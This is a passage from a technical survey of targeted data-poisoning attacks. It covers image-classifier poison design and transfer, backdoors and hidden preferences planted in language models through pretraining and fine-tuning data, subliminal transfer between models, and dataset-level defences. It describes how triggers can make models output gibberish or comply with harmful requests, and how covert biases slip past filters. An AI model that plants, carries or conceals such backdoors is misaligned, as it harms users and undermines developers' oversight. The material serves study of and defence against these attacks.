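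Zhu and colleagues tried to use poisoned ship images to make a network classify a particular frog as a ship. They tested 50 frogs, with five poisoned images for each. The victim had a network pre-trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a new last layer on 500 others, including the poisoned ones. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks, three of each of six designs. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons at each step, gave the attacker many more variations without the memory that more networks would need.

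Zhu and colleagues tested Convex Polytope and feature collision on eight victims. Six shared a design with a surrogate but had different parameters, and two had designs that the attacker had not used. Convex Polytope succeeded close to half the time or more on most victims, while feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any of them. The victims were easier to attack because Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made each one fit its 500 images very closely, so that it would also fit the poisons.

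When the victim retrained the whole network, poisons designed for the last layer's features almost never worked. Surrounding the target with poisons at several layers raised the success rate above 60% on victims with the same design as a surrogate. The poisons still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from the surrogates' in that test.

### Putting the target in the centre

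Convex Polytope stops improving the poisons once the target is inside the polytope they form, so the target often ends up close to the edge. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) fixes every poison's weight at 1/k, so the target ends up closer to the centre.

A one-dimensional example shows why this should help. Suppose two poisons lie at 0 and 10 in the surrogate's features, with one target at 1 and another at 5. If the victim places each target 2 units lower relative to the poisons, the first moves to −1 and is no longer between them, while the second moves to 3 and still is.

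In the frog test with a new last layer, Bullseye succeeded 42.5% of the time on average across the eight victims, compared with 37.25% for Convex Polytope. With ten poisons instead of five, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%. The gap was larger when victims retrained the whole network, where a version of Bullseye that averages over several random dropouts beat Convex Polytope by 26.75 percentage points. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the calculation, which cut the time to design five poisons from about 17 hours to 47 minutes.

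The attack worked only slightly better on frogs and ships than on other pairs of classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of true and wrong class in CIFAR-10, with five targets each, and the average success rate was 40.8%, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships.

The pre-training data mattered more. In the main tests, surrogates and victims were pre-trained on the same images. When the attacker had to use entirely different images from the same dataset, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and centring the target hardly helped. This case still favours the attacker, because the two sets of images share a source and the same ten classes.

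Most failures occurred because the victim's training data contained genuine frog images so close to the target that the network classified it as a frog despite the poison. Extra poisons helped by outnumbering these neighbours, even though they did not surround the target any better.

Centring also made the poisons harder to filter out with Deep k-NN, the defence that compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. When the defence checked only one neighbour, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 37.25% to 6.75%, while Bullseye's fell from 42.5% to 20.5%. Checking ten neighbours stopped both attacks when they used five poisons, but stopping Bullseye with ten poisons required checking about 22. A target that belonged to none of the victim's classes was harder to protect, because it had no genuine neighbours that could expose the poisons.

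### Victims that train from scratch

Both polytope attacks assume that the victim starts from a pre-trained network.

*MetaPoison* can attack victims that train from scratch, because it simulates short stretches of training. From a surrogate with parameters θ₀, it takes two ordinary training steps on the clean data T and the poison P:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇J(T ∪ P, θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇J(T ∪ P, θ₁)

Here J is the training objective and α is the step size. The attacker then adjusts P so that a model with parameters θ₂ comes closer to giving the target the desired wrong label. The method averages this adjustment over surrogates at different stages of training, so that the poison moves the victim model toward that label at any stage of its training.

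With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. An attack counted as a success only if the network predicted the chosen wrong class. The main test used ten bird pictures that the attacker wanted classified as dogs, with six victim networks trained for each picture. These networks had new random parameters but the same design as the surrogates.

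Another test used victims whose design differed from the surrogate's. Poison made on ResNet20 networks worked more than 70% of the time on two other designs, one of them VGG13. Poison made on VGG13 was much less effective on ResNet20, so transfer in one direction is poor evidence of transfer in the other. The suggested reason is that VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values and may help keep the poison from overfitting to the surrogate. Changing the victim's learning rate, batch size or use of random cropping weakened the attack only moderately.

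When an attacker posts images on the web, only some of them may reach the training set. *MetaPoison* tested this by designing 5,000 poisons together and giving the victim a random 500. These worked slightly better than 500 poisons designed as a complete set, so the attack does not depend on every poison reaching the training set.

Gradient matching needs only one surrogate, but Geiping and colleagues also tried matching gradients in several networks at once. They describe the gain as modest but stable, and judged that the method required too much computing for ImageNet. For ImageNet, they relied on random cropping and on repeating the design from several random starting points. Their main experiments test transfer to a new training run of the same architecture, not to a different architecture. When He and colleagues later tested the attack on a vision transformer, as described above, its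 success fell by half.

### A commercial training service

*MetaPoison* also tested its attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the network or the training method. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison designed on ResNet20, then used the trained models to classify the target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on other images hardly changed.

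This is better evidence than a test on a network that the researchers set up themselves, since they could not adjust the victim to suit the attack. But the evidence is thin because they trained only 20 models, two for each of ten birds. A rate slightly above 15% therefore means about four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 5% and 45%. The attacker also knew the rest of the training set, whereas a real attacker would not know a customer's private photographs. Hiding the network and the training method did not reliably prevent the attack, but the experiment can't show how often a real attack on such a service would succeed.

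### The same attacks under common conditions

These papers used different datasets, pixel limits and numbers of surrogates, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* retested several attacks under the same conditions, with 100 trials per experiment, a pixel limit of 8 and only one surrogate for the attacker.

In one test, the victim took a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. Aghakhani and colleagues report the results and add their own tests of the same poisons on more victims:

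| Attack | Victim uses the attacker's own ResNet-18 | Another ResNet-18 with different parameters | Four other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 4–7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 4–8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 6–9% |

Bullseye lost nearly all of its success when the attacked network had the same architecture as the attacker's copy but different parameters. Also changing the architecture made little further difference.

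Some of the remaining successes may not be due to the poison. A last layer trained on 2,500 images makes many mistakes even without poison, and some of these will happen to match the attacker's choice. A strong attack and a weak one both succeed between 4% and 10% of the time on unfamiliar networks, which is suspicious. A comparison with the same victims trained on clean data would show how many of these successes are due to transfer.

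Bullseye did much better in its own paper than in the benchmark, and the pixel limit explains only a little of the difference. When Aghakhani and colleagues used almost the same limit as the benchmark, their attack still succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 42.5% at their usual limit. The number of surrogates is a more likely reason, since they had 18 and the benchmark allowed one. The benchmark victim also had about 250 genuine images per class instead of 50, and genuine neighbours of the target were the main cause of failure in the original tests. Polytope attacks were designed to find poison that works on many networks at once, so a test with one surrogate removes their main advantage. It does, however, show how well they work for an attacker who can't assemble a varied collection of surrogates.

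The pattern was similar on Tiny ImageNet. With a new last layer, Bullseye succeeded every time on the attacker's own network and 10.5% of the time on two other designs.

Gradient matching was the most successful attack against victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisons, it succeeded 26% of the time on average across three architectures, while the other attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Geiping and colleagues had reported 45% on ResNet-18 with the same pixel limit. The ranking changed on Tiny ImageNet, where Bullseye succeeded 44% of the time against a VGG16 trained from scratch and gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time. Aghakhani and colleagues had not designed Bullseye for that setting and were surprised that it did better.

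Almost all the image classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks designed before 2019. Even the September 2026 version of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses ResNet-18 and two VGG networks. The attack success rates may therefore be poor predictors for large current models, which learn their features from far more data.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also mislead because some targets are much easier than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* looked for a way to predict which ones, using only models trained on clean data. It trained 100 models for 40 passes through CIFAR-10 and measured how often they classified each test image correctly along the way:

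EPA = (number of correct answers) / (100 models × 40 passes)

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is near 1 for an image that every model classifies correctly from early in training onwards. The paper's hypothesis is that such images are hard to poison, because they lie far from the decision boundary throughout training.

To test this, the researchers took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. They used gradient matching to push each image towards all nine wrong classes. Each attack poisoned 1% of the data and was tested on eight victims, for a total of 72,000 runs. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time on the low-EPA images and 47.3% on the high-EPA ones. The gap was wider on a VGG-13 network, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time on low-EPA targets and 9% or 22% on high-EPA ones, depending on the wrong class.

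Some images are easy targets because models trained on clean data already misclassify them. One picture of a car had an EPA of 0.0275, so these models almost never recognised it. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, a model trained on clean data already gave the attacker's answer. The paper removed these cases when it compared different wrong classes, but it seems to have kept them in the headline averages. If so, they exaggerate the poison's effect on easy images, though they don't explain why the attack so often failed on hard ones.

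A model's final confidence is not a good substitute for EPA. In one test, fully trained models gave two groups of aeroplane images the correct label with more than 99.8% confidence. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with higher EPA and 91% of the time on the group with lower EPA. A model may reach high confidence about an image only late in training, after a long period in which poison could have changed its prediction.

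For ten of the hardest images, raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 64% to 73%. For ten of the easiest, poisoning 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate.

Success also depended on which wrong class the attacker chose. Poisoning made models classify ships as the easiest wrong class 93% of the time and as the hardest 67% of the time. The paper predicts these differences with a second measure, the poisoning distance, which is the smallest single training step, taken directly on the target with the wrong label, that makes a clean model predict the attacker's chosen class. It ranked the wrong classes fairly well, except for cats and horses. On Tiny ImageNet, EPA was no longer a useful guide, perhaps because 500 images per class are too few for the models to learn stable answers.

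In all these tests, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data, so the tests are not evidence about transfer. But they affect how much weight to give the transfer experiments, many of which used few targets. *MetaPoison*'s results on unfamiliar architectures come from ten bird images. In its tests on 20 aeroplane images, success depended more on the particular image than on the pair of classes, so a different ten birds could have given a noticeably different success rate.

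The attacker's goal determines whether the average or the hard cases matter. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. That person can't switch to an easier target, so an average over random bags is a poor estimate of their chances. An attacker who would accept an error on any of thousands of images can choose the easy ones, and a defender can use EPA to find and protect those first.

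### New pictures of the same target

Another difficulty is that the scanner will not scan the bag from exactly the same angle as the attacker's photograph. In the bird tests by Chen, Dutta and colleagues described earlier, gradient matching usually failed on pictures the attacker had not used.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested single objects in a similar way, using photographs of cars on a turntable taken every three or four degrees. They excluded cars that the networks often misclassified anyway, which left 14. To get each car classified as a frog, the attacker designed five poisons around the average features of several photographs of it. With five photographs spaced evenly around the car, the attack succeeded on 49.6% of unseen angles when the victim trained only a new last layer. The success rate was more than 16 percentage points higher than with one photograph and the same number of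 poisons.

These poisons had to transfer to both other networks and other views, which makes the result more impressive than the same success rate on a single known picture. But the cars stood on a turntable, and little changed except the viewing angle. At a real checkpoint, lighting, background and partial obstruction would also vary.

### Settings and success rates

The rows below differ in their datasets, pixel limits and training methods, so it is best to compare rows for the same attack. "Last layer" means that the victim trained only a new last layer on a pre-trained network.

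| Attack and victim | What the attacker did not know | Poison | Targets | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StingRay, images | Nothing | At most 64 images | 100 | 70% |
| StingRay, images | Some features, the network or some training data | At most 64 images | 100 | 62–71% |
| StingRay, Android | Nothing | At most 0.5% | 1,717 attacks | 50% |
| StingRay, Android | 40% or 80% of the features | At most 0.5% | 1,717 attacks | 12% or 3% |
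| Convex Polytope, last layer | Parameters, and the design of two victims in eight | 5 of 500 images | 50 | 37% |
| Bullseye, last layer | The same | 5 of 500 images | 50 | 43% |
| Bullseye, last layer | The same, and the pre-training images | 5 of 500 images | 50 | 20–25% |
| Bullseye, last layer, benchmark | Nothing about the pre-trained network | 25 of 2,500 images | 100 | 85% |
| Bullseye, last layer, benchmark | Parameters only | 25 of 2,500 images | 100 | 10% |
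| Bullseye, last layer, benchmark | Parameters and design | 25 of 2,500 images | 100 | 6–9% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch, benchmark | Parameters; average over three designs | 500 of 50,000 images | 100 | 26% |
| *MetaPoison*, from scratch, ResNet20 to other designs | Parameters and design | 1% | 10 | Over 70% |
| *MetaPoison*, Google Cloud AutoML | Network and training method | 0.5% | 10 | Over 15% |

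## Poisoning language models across sizes and families

Nobody labels most of the data that a language model learns from. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web, and learns to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

where w_t is the t-th token of a document (a word or part of one) and p_θ is the probability that the model gives it after seeing the tokens before it. The text so far is the input, and the next token is the label.

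Whoever writes a document therefore writes its labels too. If a web page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is a false label for the words before it. An attacker who gets a document into the training set controls all of its labels. Premise 2 of the argument for label control, that an honest labeller would give the true label, doesn't apply because there is no labeller.

### What takes the labeller's place

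Developers still choose their sources, extract the text from web pages, and discard pages that are in the wrong language, repetitive or badly written. These steps don't check whether the text is true, so a quality filter can keep a well-written false page and discard a clumsy but accurate one.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that outsiders add to web pages would reach a training set. They simulated this by adding reader comments to saved copies of pages, not to live sites. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of all pages. For comparison, Wikipedia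 makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, so the filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

Some developers also have a model rewrite documents before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. This makes sense, since a rewriter is supposed to keep a text's meaning, including any false claims.

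Fine-tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is closer to ordinary labelling. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, and the answer is the label. A reviewer can see that an answer is wrong or that the assistant should have refused, so a clean-label attack would use answers that a careful reviewer accepts. When the label is a rating of two answers, the problems are those of poisoned preference ratings, described earlier.

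### What counts as a chosen error

An error-specific attack on a classifier of handwritten digits can aim for any of nine wrong classes. A language model has vastly more possible outputs, and an attacker rarely cares about the exact wording, so we replace the chosen class with a set of outputs S. The attack succeeds to the extent that p_θ(S | x) is high for the prompts x that interest the attacker. S might contain every phrasing of a chosen false statement or, for a backdoor that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests, every compliant answer.

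Specificity is then a matter of degree. A backdoor that produces gibberish is close to error-generic, because almost any incoherent text will do. A backdoor that switches the model from English to German is more specific, and one that produces a particular false claim is even more specific. Researchers also have to decide which outputs belong in S, often using another model as the judge, and the reported success rate depends on that decision.

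The analogy with misclassification fails when no answer is correct. Graf and colleagues used poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Favouring Boeing is not an error in the way that reading an 8 as a 3 is, so the model's answer can only be judged against the one it would have given without the poison.

### The same poison at another scale

Researchers used to describe pretraining poison as a percentage of the data. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to plant more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

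The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all. They measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage.

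The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, although the experiment can't show that the threshold is exactly the same at each model size. It lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5. But if it had grown in proportion to the training data, a threshold above 100 for the smallest model would have meant one above 2,000 for the largest.

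The classifier on a line, by contrast, needed about ten times as many poisons when it had ten times as much clean data, because clean and poisoned examples went into the same averages. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so more clean text does little to counter what the model learns from the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the poison's dilution.

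Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that some small sets of poisoned examples failed to create a backdoor alone but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example contains the trigger and shows the bad behaviour, the behaviour could depend on either the trigger or the task. Clean examples show the task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger. A reviewer who judges examples one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole set.

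Graf and colleagues' results provide another test of whether the amount or the share of poison matters. They trained models on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison at fixed rates, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table pairs models trained on similar amounts of poison, calculated from those rates. The larger model in each pair trained on roughly nine to eleven times as much text.

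| Smaller model | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference | Larger model | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 709 million | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

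Even without a trigger, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than its share of the training data does. The rows with the most poison are weaker evidence for this, because the shift levelled off at around 20 points regardless of model size.

The general damage from poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative rise was approximately Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. For a given model, the same amount of poison therefore does less damage when mixed with more clean data. An availability attack thus needs more poison as the dataset grows, but a simple backdoor apparently does not.

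Anthropic claims that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow, but limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, would need more documents in larger models. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

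### The same poison in another model family

Souly and colleagues' poison doesn't depend on any particular model's features. In their fine-tuning tests, the poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing a trigger with answers that complied. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers could train only through OpenAI's public interface. They needed no surrogate because the labels spelled out the behaviour they wanted, which is also why the mislabelled poison on the line worked for every victim.

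Poison can also hide the wanted behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that one model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the set-up, in which a "teacher" model instructed to favour owls continues sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl. This worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

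A linear approximation shows why the shared starting point could matter. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's bias is a small change Δ to them. This shifts the teacher's outputs on the training inputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter. If the student takes one small gradient step of size η to copy those outputs under squared error, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of that move with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher on any inputs therefore either moves the student toward the teacher along Δ or causes no movement along Δ. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student from another family, because it has a different J and Δ doesn't correspond to a change in its parameters.

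Later experiments mostly found weak transfer between families, or none:

- Feng and colleagues trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions and concluded that no transfer occurred.
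- *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed on a skill, counting letters, through answers to unrelated instructions. In one version, a student with the same base model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with about 27% without this training. A student from the Nemotron family reached 9.5%, no better than its controls.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated two factors that "the same model" usually combines, starting parameters and training data. They used small models in which they could vary both, and compared each student with control students trained on unbiased numbers.

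| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

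Transfer does not strictly require anything in the table, but sharing the whole model makes it much stronger. The gains are increases in the probability of naming the chosen animal. In the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so transfer might be weaker in practical training.

Transfer can also fail because of the training settings. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all of a student's parameters were trained instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues found that the effect returned under full training with enough data. With 25,800 examples, the fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest LoRA add-on. With 500,000 examples,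 full training also transferred the preference strongly.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., February 2026) reported that covert preferences can pass between models of different families through fine-tuning data.

The two findings are compatible if data can carry a trait in two ways. Some of the signal may depend on the internal features of one base model, as the linear approximation suggests. A student with a different base model has different features and picks up little of this signal, just as a victim on the line with a different w gives less weight to the hidden quantity. Ordinary language can also carry faint cues through its meaning, and models from different families respond to many of the same cues. Number sequences can carry few cues of this kind.

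Feng and colleagues found evidence for such cues in the Phantom Transfer data. For one target, a preference for Catholicism, about one example in 200 contained a word that hinted at it, such as "grace" or "reverence". A different AI judge rejected about half of these examples but only 2% of the others. Students trained on a fresh version of the data filtered by that judge named Catholicism about half as often, though this test used only one training run per setting.

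Tang and colleagues found something similar when a student learned from the probabilities of the teacher's most likely next words. In one test, a preference passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one, but almost none of it remained after they excluded animal names from the training loss. Meaning may not explain all of the transfer, because number sequences sometimes carry a weak preference between model families. Perhaps models trained on similar text also learn some of the same associations between numbers and words.

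The effect in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with twice as many of each. If the signal is a slight tendency across many ordinary answers, clean answers of the same kind would dilute it. Clean text would dilute a backdoor less because it seldom contains the rare trigger.

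### After further training

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters to users only if it survives later training. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The attack's success slowly declined, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data. They did not test realistic post-training.

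Clean preference training suppressed the fine-tuning backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, as described earlier. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one of two kinds of poison produced a backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The other produced a much weaker backdoor. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, more than 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The result is therefore poor evidence that 250 documents could produce a lasting backdoor.

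The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift caused by the highest poisoning rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The paper on agentic backdoors suggests that size has the opposite effect for triggers, with larger models retaining rare associations better. Both could be true, because fine-tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, which may weaken a planted preference, but rarely includes the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of poison and the same further training.

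### Checking the dataset as a whole

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that worked on the training data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed that something was wrong. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, had more success by looking for a tendency across the whole dataset instead of suspicious examples. They compute

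Φ = (1/n) Σ [φ(a_i) − r_i]

where φ(a_i) is a list of numbers representing the meaning of answer a_i, and r_i is the average representation of clean models' answers to the same prompt. Subtracting r_i removes what any model would say, and averaging over n answers makes a faint but consistent difference visible. They then look for the topics closest to Φ in a large vocabulary.

When the defender had a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, a term related to the hidden bias appeared among the 20 closest topics in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When that model was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%. The closest topics often revealed only a general category, such as religion, and the method can't distinguish praise from criticism.

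Every dataset in this test was fully poisoned and had only one bias. Because Φ is an average, poisoning only a tenth of the answers would make the difference about a tenth as large, while differences in style between the unknown model and the clean ones could remain. Graf and colleagues suggest also checking where text comes from, for example by filtering reader comments separately from the rest of the page, or by comparing copies of a page saved at different times to find text that outsiders added.
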